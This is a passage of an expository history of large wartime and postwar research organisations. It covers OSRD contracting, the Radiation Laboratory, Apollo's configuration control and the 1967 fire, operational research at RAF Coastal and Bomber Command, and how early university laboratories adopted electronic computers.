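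Both accounts can be accurate descriptions, because the typing room and the codebreaking sections did different kinds of work, but they give conflicting explanations for Bletchley's success. In *What can Bletchley Park teach us about organisations* (2012), Lamont reads Grey as suggesting that the chaos itself may have helped. Grey and Sturdy likewise believe that the confused chain of command made it easier for the most able people to lead, but leave the argument for another paper.

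The evidence that Bletchley's freedom helped its work is fairly weak. Much of the praise for that freedom comes from people who enjoyed it, in an internal history of Hut 3 and in interviews with veterans some sixty years later. In several cases the agency did better after it replaced informal arrangements with formal ones, such as timing records for the bombes and a single section to control the listening stations. Smith's account of the bombes suggests that the agency rarely planned such changes, and usually mechanized or reorganized only after a crisis forced it to.

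## Contracting and coordination in wartime research and the Apollo program

Bletchley Park brought its codebreaking staff together in one organization. The United States expanded its wartime research mainly by paying universities and companies to do it, and twenty years later the Apollo program did the same on a much larger scale. Contracting lets an agency use existing laboratories, so it has fewer people to recruit and train itself. But the researchers then work for hundreds of separate employers, and somebody has to make sure their results fit together.

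### The wartime research office

In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee of civilian scientists for weapons research. A year later Roosevelt made it part of a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush ran until it closed in 1947. OSRD also took on military medicine and did more of the work of turning laboratory devices into usable ones than the committee had.

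The agency stayed small. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, put its peak at about 1,500 people, 850 of them full-time employees. Its budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million the next year and $142.5 million the year after that. By mid-1946 the agency had spent more than $536 million. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, later counted 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, an average of about $240,000 each contract. Ten states received 90% of the money.

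Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own scientists, the armed services and Allied governments. A section of specialists turned an idea into a short proposal that named possible contractors and estimated the cost and duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He required first that a project help win the current war, so he gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars.

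In medical research, by contrast, laboratories sent in proposals, and more than thirty committees of medical researchers graded them. Reviewing on this scale was new in medicine, and it gave OSRD access to hundreds of qualified reviewers who were not on its payroll.

To find contractors, OSRD surveyed universities about their staff, equipment and current research. It favored those that could start work while adding the fewest people and buildings, even if they cost more. By October 1941 its projects already involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, as ranked in a standard directory of scientists.

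### What a contract said

The government had paid for little outside research before the war except in agriculture, so OSRD had to invent its own form of contract. A contractor agreed to study a stated problem and deliver a final report by a certain date. The contract did not specify how to do the work, because neither side could know that in advance. It usually ran for a short period, such as six months, and both sides informally understood that OSRD would extend it if the work was going well. Reviewers could evaluate a proposal within a week, and contractors often started work with only a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

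OSRD also paid overhead, meaning a share of general costs such as buildings, heating and administration. The usual rates were 50% of wages for universities and 100% for companies. Without these payments, a university that lent its physicists to the government would have lost money on every project.

Patents caused more trouble because OSRD's first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. They had spent years and their own money building expertise, and could have lost the right to use inventions they might soon have made anyway. OSRD then offered a second version that let the company patent its inventions and gave the government a free license for military use. OSRD kept the original terms for medicine and for large university laboratories it had paid to set up.

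OSRD could not use money to replace scientists whom the army had drafted, so it had an office that requested draft deferments for OSRD and contractor staff. The Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards* reports that the authorities granted thousands. Gross and Sampat find that OSRD had to ration people more than money, which fits Goolsbee's finding that the limited supply of scientists constrains what extra research spending can achieve.

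### Getting laboratories and the services to work together

The army and navy each had representatives on OSRD's governing committees. Every research division also had liaison officers from the services, who arranged field tests, passed on information and helped get devices into mass production. The services often moved these officers to other posts before they had learned much about the research, and OSRD never fully solved this problem. A separate office found manufacturers that could make enough units for a field test, from a single radar set to thousands of rockets.

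OSRD's divisions sometimes fought over projects that fell under more than one of them. For example, radar that automatically aimed guns belonged to both the radar division and the fire-control division. OSRD settled one such dispute by setting up a joint project, and Bush settled another by making the decision himself. The Naval Research Laboratory saw the new agency as a competitor, so Bush looked for support elsewhere in the navy.

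Getting devices used could also require sending civilian scientists to the front. This practice overlapped with operational research, the scientific study of military operations.

Historians generally consider OSRD a success, but much of what they know about its methods comes from people who worked there. Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had postwar policies to promote. OSRD also had an almost unlimited budget and contractors who were eager to help because of the war, so it is hard to say how much its procedures contributed to its success.

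### The Radiation Laboratory

OSRD's largest program was radar, which detects ships and aircraft by bouncing radio waves off them. In 1940 British scientists brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that produced short radio waves powerful enough for compact, accurate radar. That November, physicists started work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in a laboratory misnamed the Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose.

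According to the American Institute of Physics, the laboratory grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people by late 1945. Its staff therefore doubled about every eight months on average, compared with about every twelve months at Bletchley Park. Its contracts totaled about $107 million, a fifth of OSRD's spending.

As the laboratory grew, someone proposed splitting it among several universities. OSRD's weapons committee refused because it thought splitting it would make the work less efficient and harder to keep secret. In a radar set, the transmitter, antenna, receiver and display affect each other, so their designers needed to work closely together. Work on jamming enemy radar was different enough to separate, and it moved to a laboratory at Harvard that grew to about 800 people.

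At first, the physicists expected to build a rough working model and hand it to a manufacturer. This failed because few companies had made such equipment, and hundreds of subcontractors also had to learn how to make the parts. Companies began sending engineers to MIT to learn about a device and draw up its production plans. By the last years of the war, the manufacturer's engineers often joined a project at the start, and the laboratory's researchers stayed with it through production. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the companies needed prior related knowledge to use the laboratory's results, and they got it by taking part in the research.

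MIT News credits the laboratory with designing almost half of the radar deployed in the war and more than 100 different systems. It closed on December 31, 1945, and most of its staff returned to universities, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which inherited some of its people and methods. Closing it so quickly was easier because many of the scientists had university jobs to return to.

### Paying for several methods at once

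OSRD could develop radar step by step because the basic science was known. But nobody knew which method would produce enough uranium-235 or plutonium for an atomic bomb. In May 1942 OSRD was funding three methods of separating uranium-235 and two of making plutonium. The heads of the research proposed building pilot plants for all five before any had been proven, because they feared Germany was ahead.

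Suppose each of the five methods has a 30% chance of working in time, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. With four methods it is 76%, so the fifth adds seven percentage points at the full cost of another program. The benefit is smaller if the methods can fail for the same reason. If a bomb had turned out to be impossible, for instance, all five plants would have been useless.

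OSRD's researchers dropped the centrifuge method by the spring of 1943 and one of the plutonium methods soon afterward. OSRD had spent $19 million on fission by May of that year, when the army took over the contracts as part of its Manhattan Project. The whole project cost about $2 billion, most of it for production plants, so the expensive part of pursuing rival methods was building full-size plants. The uranium plants were also less like rivals than the plan suggested, because in 1945 engineers passed partly enriched uranium from one to the next.

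Parallel research could also delay the method that worked. OSRD supported attempts to synthesize penicillin while drug companies learned to grow it from mold in bulk. Some companies reportedly hesitated to build plants for growing the mold because a cheap synthetic version would have made the plants worthless. The attempts at synthesis failed, and by June 1945 American companies were growing enough penicillin each month to treat about 650,000 patients.

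OSRD's malaria program tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans, but soldiers ended up taking atabrine, which had been on the market before the war. Research still helped by showing that atabrine was safe and effective, and General MacArthur then more or less ordered his troops to use it. The program also produced a better drug, chloroquine, but too late for the war.

### Apollo's money and workforce

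In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the moon before 1970. NASA, the civilian space agency, was less than three years old. The table gives rounded figures for all of NASA, not just Apollo.

| Year | NASA's budget | NASA employees | Contractors' employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $1.0 billion | 17,000 | 58,000 |
| 1963 | $3.7 billion | 30,000 | 218,000 |
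| 1965 | $5.3 billion | 34,000 | 377,000 |
| 1967 | $5.0 billion | 36,000 | 273,000 |
| 1969 | $4.0 billion | 34,000 | 187,000 |

The figure of 400,000 people often given for Apollo is close to the 1965 total, which includes people working on satellites and other programs. Contractors employed about 92% of them, and NASA spent 80 to 90% of its budget on contracts. According to American Spacecraft's *Searching for Order*, the Apollo spacecraft cost $1 billion a year in the mid-1960s, a third of the program's spending.

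In 1965 NASA had eleven contractor employees for each of its own, so it needed people who could judge the contractors' work. Many of its engineers had built rockets or aircraft, either in the army's missile team under Wernher von Braun or in the older government aeronautics laboratories that NASA had taken over. Headquarters had fewer such people. American Spacecraft's *Command Modules and Program Changes* describes how James Webb, NASA's administrator, hired General Electric to supply technical specialists. He also asked the head of AT&T to form a company, Bellcomm, to advise on engineering decisions. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that an organization could buy absorptive capacity, but these specialists worked alongside NASA's staff for years and could learn what the agency needed.

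### How NASA kept the parts compatible

Three companies each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket. One of them also built the spacecraft for the crew, and a fourth company built the lander. NASA and its contractors used four main methods to make sure everything fit together and worked.

An interface document described a place where two parts meet. For the joint between two rocket stages, it gave the position of every bolt, the purpose of every wire and the forces that each side had to withstand. Once both companies had agreed to it, each could design its own stage without following every decision at the other. If ten companies each build one section of a stack, there are nine joints to document instead of 45 pairs of companies that need to talk. But a document about a single joint can't show how a heavier section affects the whole rocket.

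**Configuration control** meant that nobody could change an approved part until others had reviewed the effects. If an engineer wanted a larger battery in the spacecraft, she filed a request, and the people responsible for weight, wiring, cooling, cost and schedule each estimated how the change would affect their part of the program. A board then considered the request, and its chairman decided. If he approved it, staff updated the drawings, test procedures and spare parts to match the new design.

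Each major piece of equipment went through a fixed series of reviews. At a preliminary review, engineers checked the general design before a company worked out the details. At a critical review, they checked the finished drawings before the company started manufacturing. Later they compared the first finished unit with its drawings, and before launch they judged whether everything was ready to fly. The early reviews could save the most money, since errors are usually cheaper to correct on paper, but engineers had the least evidence to go on at that stage.

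Von Braun's engineers had planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages, then add the real ones over several flights. In late 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, told them to fly the complete rocket from the start, an approach called all-up testing. Stepwise testing makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but every flight uses up an expensive rocket and several months. It also makes sense only if engineers expect the early flights to fail, because a successful early flight tests only part of the rocket. All-up testing depended on thorough testing on the ground.

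The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, and two of its engines shut down early. Engineers thought they understood the faults well enough to fix them without another test flight, so the third carried three astronauts around the moon that December.

Much of this came from the air force's missile programs. Early in those programs, engineers sometimes altered missiles without recording the changes, so when a test failed, nobody could be sure what had flown. Mueller had seen all-up testing while working for the company that provided systems engineering for the air force's missiles. Samuel Phillips, the air force general who became Apollo's program director, had run the Minuteman missile program and brought many officers with him. His "Apollo Program Development Plan" of January 1965 set out in 17 parts how NASA would manage the work.

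### The Phillips review and the fire

These methods did not stop the largest contractor, North American Aviation, from falling behind. It was building both the crew's spacecraft and the rocket's second stage. In late 1965 Phillips led a review of the company, which NASA says it ordered because of North American's "continual failure" to make the progress Apollo required. On December 19 Phillips wrote to J. Leland Atwood, the company's president, that he was not satisfied with either program and saw no good reason to expect improvement. His team thought the division doing this work had too many people and would do better with fewer. The division had grown so fast that adding staff may have become part of the problem, as Brooks's law would predict.

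On January 27, 1967, a fire in an Apollo spacecraft killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held almost pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and a lot of material that burns easily in oxygen. Investigators suspected an electrical fault but never established exactly what started the fire. The crew could not open the hatch in time because it opened inward and the pressure held it shut. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it.

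NASA's review board also found poor control over changes. When North American delivered the spacecraft, 113 significant engineering orders had not been carried out, and engineers issued 623 more afterward. The number of changes made it harder to know exactly what was in the cabin, though it does not explain the fire.

Phillips's team found serious problems at the company more than a year before the fire, but senators first learned of the review when Congress investigated. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *NASA-Spacecraft Contractor Relations* (1968) describes the company's problems with schedule, cost and performance. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes that the review had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had not kept Congress fully informed. Even Webb, the head of the agency, was apparently unaware that the report existed, according to NASA.

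Engineers gave the spacecraft a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, protected the wiring and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. NASA and North American both replaced their spacecraft managers. George Low, who took over at NASA, ran a weekly control board that included the heads of the main engineering groups. By Low's count, the board considered 1,697 changes in 90 meetings between June 1967 and July 1969, or about 19 a meeting, and approved 1,341. Senior managers had to spend much of their week on these changes.

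American Spacecraft's *Race with the Decade* gives an example of how the new system worked. Managers had decided to accept some cable that did not meet the new fire rules and to wrap one bundle. The head of a materials review board questioned the decision. Low reminded him that the materials board could only make recommendations, but then required every such exception to go through the control board and on to Phillips in Washington. The first crewed Apollo flight took place in October 1968, almost 21 months after the fire.

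### When the work ran out

By the time Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, contractors had about half as many jobs on NASA programs as in 1965. Most of the people who designed and built the rockets had finished their work, and Congress had been cutting NASA's budget since the mid-1960s to pay for the Vietnam War and social programs. NASA stopped ordering new Saturn V rockets in 1968 and canceled three planned moon landings in 1970.

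NASA's own staff shrank much less than its contractors' did. Contracts let the agency cut back quickly, but the companies and their workers bore most of the burden. An engineer who had spent five years on a moon rocket could not easily return to an earlier job, as a physicist from the Radiation Laboratory often could. When engineering teams broke up, the companies also lost knowledge that existed mainly in people's experience of working together.

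### Later inventions and economic growth

Both programs bought research for a specific purpose, and economists have since asked whether it had wider benefits. In their 2023 paper, Gross and Sampat compared "clusters", each consisting of one technology in one American county, from 1930 to 1970. For each cluster they measured r, the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. In simplified form, their equation is:

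ln(patents in year t) = βₜ ln(r) + a constant for the cluster + a constant for the year

The cluster's constant accounts for places that always produced many patents, and the year's constant accounts for national trends. The coefficient βₜ then measures how much more a cluster's patents had changed by year t if OSRD had been more important there.

Before 1940, patenting followed similar trends in clusters that later did more and less OSRD research. Afterward, if two clusters had filed the same number of patents a year before the war, but OSRD funded twice the share of wartime patents in one (10% rather than 5%, for example), that cluster tended to file about 20% more patents than the other by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the Radiation Laboratory, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and then fell, but by 1965 they were more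 than ten times their prewar level.

OSRD did not choose places at random, and the places it chose might have grown anyway. Gross and Sampat answer that it chose projects for military rather than commercial reasons, and that the similar prewar trends make it less likely that these places would have grown anyway. Patents also rose among inventors and firms that had not taken part in the war work. Later government funding helped, but the growth did not depend on it. Inventors may also have moved between counties, which is a harder problem because the gap between places would then widen even if the country as a whole invented no more. However, the paper finds that American patenting in OSRD's technologies pulled ahead of foreign patenting after the war, which suggests a national gain.

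In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied how NASA's spending affected manufacturing. NASA might have given contracts to places that were already growing, so they needed a measure of which places were suited to space work before the space race began. According to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, they used declassified CIA documents to identify technologies relevant to space, then looked for counties whose industries already specialized in them. They followed these industries from 1947 to 1992.

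Space-related industries in these places gained output, jobs and capital, but Kantor and Whalley call the program's economic effects "only modest". In a 2023 draft of *Moonshot*, they had called the effects "meaningful", though similar in size to those of other government spending. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, says the study found limited evidence of widespread growth across the country.

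The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A county can file many more patents without producing many more goods, and a larger aerospace industry does not necessarily make other industries more productive. Gross and Sampat found more jobs and new firms in related industries, but their main evidence is about invention. Kantor and Whalley set a harder test by asking whether research spending raised output more than other spending would.

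The programs also differed. OSRD funded dozens of technologies when the government funded almost no other research of this kind. Many of them, such as radar electronics and antibiotics, had obvious civilian uses. By the 1960s the government was already a major funder of research, and much of NASA's money went into building equipment that only NASA needed. These explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them directly.

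### What both programs started with

Both programs built on existing resources. OSRD could put most of the country's leading physicists to work within 16 months because universities had trained them before the war. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped Bush run the agency, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Apollo drew on companies that had spent the 1950s building missiles and jet aircraft, and engineers had started developing the Saturn V's largest engine before Kennedy announced the goal.

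Outsiders could also see whether the programs had succeeded, because they could check whether a radar set showed an approaching aircraft or whether the astronauts landed on the moon and returned. Managers could use these criteria to settle arguments and decide which work to stop, but not to detect in 1966 that a spacecraft cabin was unsafe.

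## Placing scientists inside military commands

Scientists in wartime laboratories could deliver a good radar set without knowing how well crews used it in combat. Operational research placed scientists at military headquarters, where they studied how existing weapons and forces performed and advised the commander on using them better. A group of radar scientists did this at the fighter headquarters of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) from September 1939.

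In September 1941, the physicist Patrick Blackett, a naval officer in the First World War, made the case to the navy's senior staff for placing scientists inside military commands. In *Scientists at the Operational Level*, Blackett (1941) argued that the useful data were the signals, track charts and combat reports in operations rooms. Secrecy generally kept weapons laboratories from seeing these, so scientists had to analyze them at headquarters or not at all. He also thought officers had too little training in probability.

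In one of Blackett's examples, a laboratory calculates that weapon A is 50% better than weapon B, but combat records show two successes for A and four for B. If crews use both equally often and the laboratory is right, A should produce three of every five successes. It would still produce two or fewer out of six about 18% of the time, so the records are only weak evidence against the laboratory's calculation. Blackett expected that scientists would often end up confirming the common-sense view, but he thought that even then numbers would help commanders avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

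### The section at Coastal Command

RAF Coastal Command protected shipping and attacked German submarines (U-boats). Blackett became its commander's scientific adviser in March 1941, and its operational research section started work that June. Blackett wanted people who would question established rules, whatever their field. HistoryNet quotes a recruit who counted three physicists, four mathematicians, two astronomers and eight biologists and physiologists, one of them an expert on oysters. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the section never had more than about 25 members.

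The section's head ranked below the heads of the staff branches, but he answered to the commander and could see him whenever necessary. The scientists designed the form crews used to report attacks, put the answers on punched cards and measured photographs of the attacks. They left routine statistics to a separate group, whereas Fighter Command's section took on so much of that work that its research suffered.

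In early 1944, the scientists investigated whether radar operators' watches were too long. They compared the number of contacts at each point in a watch with the number of watches that lasted that long. Operators did best after about 15 minutes and poorly after 40. Researchers at Cambridge independently reached the same conclusion, and both groups recommended watches of no more than half an hour. Coastal Command chose 45 minutes, down from an average of well over an hour.

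H. Larnder, who headed the section in 1943, described the formal procedure. The scientist drafted a report explaining the method and its reliability, the staff branch concerned added comments, and the commander or his senior staff officer decided whether to circulate it. Larnder thought the section could speak bluntly inside the command. But he wanted reports for outside readers rewritten to conceal how badly the command had been using its equipment, so other commands could learn the best method without learning what had gone wrong.

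Other people could also refuse the section's advice or ignore it:

| What the scientists wanted | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful explosive for depth charges | The Admiralty, which ran the navy | Delay until April 1942, because other weapons had priority |
| Many small bombs instead of a heavier one | A meeting with no scientist present | Work went ahead on a 600-pound bomb |
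| Continued patrols in the Bay of Biscay | The commander, after a dispute in a government committee | More patrols, but not at the expense of convoys or the bombing of Germany |

The scientists were not always right. In the second case, the existing 250-pound depth charge turned out to be better than either alternative.

### Setting the depth charges

Early in the war, aircraft had almost no effective weapon against submarines. *Aircraft versus submarine* (Körner, 2014) describes an RAF crew that mistakenly attacked a British submarine and hit it squarely, but broke only four light bulbs. Depth charges, which explode underwater at a preset depth, were more powerful but still sank few U-boats. The physicist E. J. Williams analyzed the attacks up to August 1941 for Coastal Command and found that about 1% had definitely sunk a U-boat and another 2.5% had probably done so.

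Crews usually set the charges to explode 100 to 150 feet down, or after a one-second delay. The deeper settings suited a U-boat that had seen the aircraft and dived. But once the U-boat had been underwater for a while, the aircrew no longer knew where it was, so even the right depth seldom helped. Williams found that in about 40% of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. He estimated that such a U-boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been under longer. On those figures, these attacks accounted for 4 / (4 + 0.6), or 87%, of the potential kills.

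A depth charge could sink a U-boat only if it exploded within 15 to 20 feet of the U-boat. A charge that exploded at a depth of 100 feet could do little harm to anything less than 80 feet down. One that exploded at 25 feet could reach a U-boat on or just below the surface.

The change to a shallower detonation depth took almost a year because no available detonator worked at less than 100 feet. One that worked at 25 feet arrived in July 1942, three months after a stronger explosive called Torpex. The share of attacks on visible U-boats that ended in a sinking rose from 2 or 3% in 1941 to about 40% in 1944, but the new depth was only one of the reasons. HistoryNet reports that a similar American change, from 75 feet to 25, immediately made attacks five times as lethal. In the British record, the effect of the new depth is harder to separate from other causes, and Baxter emphasizes the Torpex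 charge.

According to Lancaster University, the section found that the force of an explosion fell roughly with the square of the distance. Extending the lethal radius by 20% would therefore take about 44% more power, which made changes to depth and spacing more attractive than better explosives.

Spacing mattered because aircraft dropped several charges in a row. Photographs showed errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line of flight, though crews believed they usually missed by about 20. The scientists recommended widening the gap between charges from 36 feet to 100. A row of six would then cover 500 feet instead of 180, so a badly aimed attack would have a better chance of catching the U-boat. They calculated that kills would rise from 19% to 26% of attacks, and Coastal Command adopted the new spacing in March 1943.

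### How large a convoy should be

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys escorted by warships. The Admiralty preferred about 40 ships to a convoy and generally prohibited more than 60. Blackett, who had moved to the Admiralty by January 1942, had his group there examine this rule.

If a convoy keeps the same shape and spacing, doubling its ships doubles its area but lengthens its perimeter by a factor of only √2, or about 41%. If six escorts protect 40 ships, a convoy of 80 needs about 8.5 to keep the same distance between escorts, while two convoys of 40 need 12. Even fewer extra escorts are needed if they sail well outside the convoy. For a circular convoy with a radius of 2 miles and escorts 3 miles beyond it, doubling the ships lengthens the escorts' circle by only 17%, so seven escorts can protect all 80 ships.

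Blackett's group also concluded that U-boats were about as likely to find a small convoy as a large one, and that once past the escorts, a U-boat sank about the same number of ships in either. If an attack sinks four ships, a convoy of 40 loses 10% and a convoy of 80 loses 5%. This reasoning fits the records for 1941 and 1942, when convoys of fewer than 40 ships lost about 2.5% of their ships and larger ones lost about 1.1%.

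These results were observational, and the larger convoys may have sailed at safer times or on safer routes. Large convoys also take longer to assemble and unload, so each ship makes fewer voyages. The Admiralty allowed larger convoys from the spring of 1943, just as other defenses, including air cover, were improving. By the Air Ministry's figures, threatened convoys had lost 75 ships in 43 days without air cover and 24 in 38 days with it. The U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic that May, so it is hard to tell how many ships the larger convoys saved.

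### The American rule about large improvements

Blackett's memorandum inspired the U.S. Navy to set up its own group in 1942. The physicist Philip Morse led it, and he and George Kimball described its approach in *Methods of operations research*, a manual that was classified at first (Morse and Kimball, 1951). They advised comparing an operation's actual performance with what was theoretically possible and looking for gaps of more than about a factor of three (√10, which they called a hemibel), because combat data were so poor that smaller gaps could easily come from errors in the data.

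Coastal Command estimated how many sightings to expect by multiplying the area searched by the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile. If aircraft fly for 1,000 hours at 130 miles an hour and can see five miles to each side, they search 1.3 million square miles. With one surfaced U-boat per 10,000 square miles, they should make 130 sightings. If they report only 26, something is wrong with the search. Coastal Command could estimate the density to within about 20% at best, but an error of that size would still leave at least 104 expected sightings, four times the number reported.

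The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* says that improvements by factors of 3 or 10 were common, though that may partly reflect what analysts chose to study. An analyst who strictly followed the rule of pursuing only such large gains might have ignored the wider spacing of depth charges, which raised estimated kills by a factor of only 1.4, or seven more U-boats sunk for every 100 attacks.

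### The dispute over bombing cities

In 1941 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, ordered a study of 650 photographs taken during night raids on Germany and occupied Europe. Gordon's review of *The Science of Bombing*, a book by the historian Randall Wakelam, summarizes the results. Among crews who reported attacking their target under a full moon, only two in five had come within five miles of it. In thick haze, the share was one in fifteen. Many senior officers rejected the report, but the head of the RAF responded by recommending an operational research section for Bomber Command.

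By February 1942 the government had also decided to aim at whole cities, which required less accuracy. On March 30 Cherwell sent Churchill a calculation to support this. He assumed that Britain would build 10,000 heavy bombers by mid-1943, that each would drop about 40 tons of bombs before it was lost, and that each ton dropped on a built-up area would make 100 to 200 people homeless. If half the bombs hit such areas, 20 to 40 million people would lose their homes, enough to cover most of the population of Germany's 58 largest towns.

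The estimate depended heavily on its assumptions. With 7,000 bombers and a quarter of the bombs hitting built-up areas, the result falls to between 7 and 14 million. Blackett and Henry Tizard, another senior government scientist, challenged the figures. According to C. P. Snow, whose 1960 lectures made the dispute famous, Tizard thought the estimate of destroyed houses was five times too high, Blackett thought it was six times too high, and the postwar survey found it was ten times too high. Blackett also wanted more long-range aircraft for the war against U-boats.

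The bombing went ahead. The policy was already in force when Cherwell wrote, so he was defending a decision the government had made, although Snow told the story as a contest between scientists. Tizard mainly questioned whether the bombing could be decisive as soon as Cherwell claimed, and did not reject it in principle.

### Freeman Dyson at Bomber Command

The physicist Freeman Dyson joined Bomber Command's section in July 1943, aged 19. In *A Failure of Intelligence*, Dyson (2006) recalls that the command told crews their chances would improve with experience. He compared experienced and new crews on the same operations and found no difference in losses, but the command never accepted this result.

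Dyson and his superior, Reuben Smeed, also wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber. They estimated that this would make the aircraft 50 miles an hour faster and cut the crew from seven to five. Even if just as many bombers had been shot down, they would have carried 29% fewer men. Dyson blames Basil Dickins, the head of the section, for never pressing the proposal on Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command.

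He also blames the section, and himself, for failing to realize sooner that German fighters were flying beneath bombers and firing upward from where the crews could not see them. The finding about experience suggested an attack that skill could not prevent, but the scientists did not follow it up. They learned about the upward-firing guns too late to do anything about them.

One of Dyson's studies supported what the command already wanted. Crews feared colliding if they flew close together, while their commanders thought a dense stream of bombers was safer. Dyson knew of seven collisions over Germany that both aircraft had survived. In training over England, about three collisions were fatal for every nonfatal one, so he estimated 21 fatal collisions over Germany. That meant 42 bombers lost in 60,000 flights, or 0.07%, compared with a total loss rate of about 5%.

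Other accounts are more favorable to the command. Wakelam argues in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* that Harris and his staff accepted and used scientific advice, and the Air Ministry says Harris drew heavily on it. The evidence on both sides is weak. Dyson was writing more than 60 years later and had been too junior to know everything Dickins told Harris. Gordon points out that Wakelam relied heavily on the section's own report about its work.

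The accounts may also describe different kinds of advice. In Wakelam's model, the commander or his staff define a problem, the scientists study it, and the commander decides whether to adopt their solution. Harris could use much advice on navigation and bombing aids this way without asking whether bombing cities was a good strategy. Dyson, in *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, says nobody ever told the command its basic strategy was wrong.

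### Access, independence and agreement

Access to the headquarters improved the research. When Fighter Command's section moved to another town in 1943, away from the operations and intelligence staff, the quality of its work soon fell. Dyson says Bomber Command disliked civilians visiting squadrons, so most of his colleagues stayed in their offices. But access did not guarantee influence. Dickins had the same right to see his commander as the head of Coastal Command's section had to see his.

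Dyson attributes the difference between Blackett and Dickins to independence. Blackett had a university career to return to and could threaten to resign, while Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on Harris. This may explain why Dickins avoided unwelcome subjects, but Blackett's independence did not help him win the argument over bombing.

Sharing the commander's goals seems to have mattered most. Because everyone at Coastal Command wanted to sink more U-boats, its scientists could tell officers that their aim was poor. The advice contradicted the officers' beliefs about their methods, but accepting it would help them do the job they already had. Blackett and Tizard, by contrast, were questioning how much of the war effort should go into a command's job.

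The quality of the evidence may also have played a part. Coastal Command could count attacks and kills within months. During the raids on Berlin in 1943 and 1944, cloud hid the city for weeks at a time and crews could not photograph the damage, so the commanders of those raids had less reason to give up what they believed.

### What the officers already knew

Scientists did not come up with all of these ideas. The Air Ministry notes that Coastal Command's staff already understood the importance of attacking surfaced U-boats, and that a December 1939 paper had made the same point. Before the section existed, one of the command's groups had also asked to paint the undersides of its aircraft a lighter color. Maurice Kirby, a historian of British operational research, has pointed out that the RAF had built much of the air defense system before radar.

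The historian William Thomas develops this argument in his book *Rational Action*. In CASTAC's *Negotiating Expertise*, he writes that operational research built on officers' expertise by clarifying their reasoning and gathering data to test it. Officers could usually judge whether the advice helped. Blackett took a similar view in 1953, describing the work as a slow inquiry by scientists who had "soaked themselves in the atmosphere of an operational command".

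*Seamen, Scientists, Historians and Strategy*, an address on naval history, gives officers less credit and argues that strategists did not know the quantitative record of their profession's past operations. Blackett had likewise warned in his memorandum that staffs often did not know what their forces were achieving. Coastal Command's officers may have known which U-boats to attack, but they accepted crews' claims about how accurately they aimed until the scientists measured the photographs.

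## How laboratories adopted electronic computers, 1945 to 1965

The ENIAC, finished in 1945 for the U.S. Army, is often called the first general-purpose electronic computer. It ran about 1,000 times as fast as earlier mechanical machines, according to *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026). Unlike the scientists who joined military commands, it could not recognize a mistaken instruction or an absurd answer, so people still had to prepare each problem and judge the result.

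### What a laboratory needed besides the machine

A scientist first had to put the problem into numerical form. An equation may describe the temperature at every point of a metal bar at every moment, but a computer can only handle a finite list of numbers. The usual solution is to pick evenly spaced points and move forward in short time steps:

new temperature = old temperature + r × (left neighbor + right neighbor − 2 × old temperature)

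The number r grows with the time step. If one point is at 100 degrees and the rest are at 0, r = 0.25 gives that point a new temperature of 50, which is reasonable. A time step four times as long makes r = 1, and the temperature goes to −100 after one step and 300 after the next. The computer would carry out both calculations equally well, so somebody had to know which time step was safe.

Next, a programmer had to turn the method into instructions for a particular machine, which few people could do. Smithsonian Magazine reports that when Klara von Neumann trained five people to program the ENIAC in the late 1940s, the only others who knew the machine well were her husband John and the physicist Nick Metropolis.

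Operators loaded the cards or tape and restarted the computer when it failed, which the ENIAC did every few hours. Somebody also had to check the output. Running a program twice could reveal a random machine fault, but a programming mistake would produce the same wrong answer both times, so people also tested the program on a case they had already solved by hand.

### Shared computing centers

In 1951 a UNIVAC I, one of the first computers on the market, cost $1.5 million, or about $15 million in today's money. Few laboratories could afford one, so universities set up computing centers that served the whole campus. Aldighieri and Malpassi traced 2,200 installations at 184 American research universities and found that just over half were in such centers. The last of the 184 universities got its first computer in 1969.

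The money usually came from outside the ordinary research budget. New York University got its first computer in 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. The National Science Foundation paid for other computers and required the universities that received them to give everyone on campus access. The cheaper IBM 650, released in 1954, was the first computer at 49 of the universities.

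A computing center let laboratories share programmers and operators as well as the machine. The University of Cambridge's Mathematical Laboratory built its own computer, the EDSAC, which ran its first program in 1949. The staff kept a library of short, tested programs for common steps such as taking a square root, so a biologist or astronomer did not have to write them again. Users punched their programs on paper tape and hung the tapes on a line to be run in turn.

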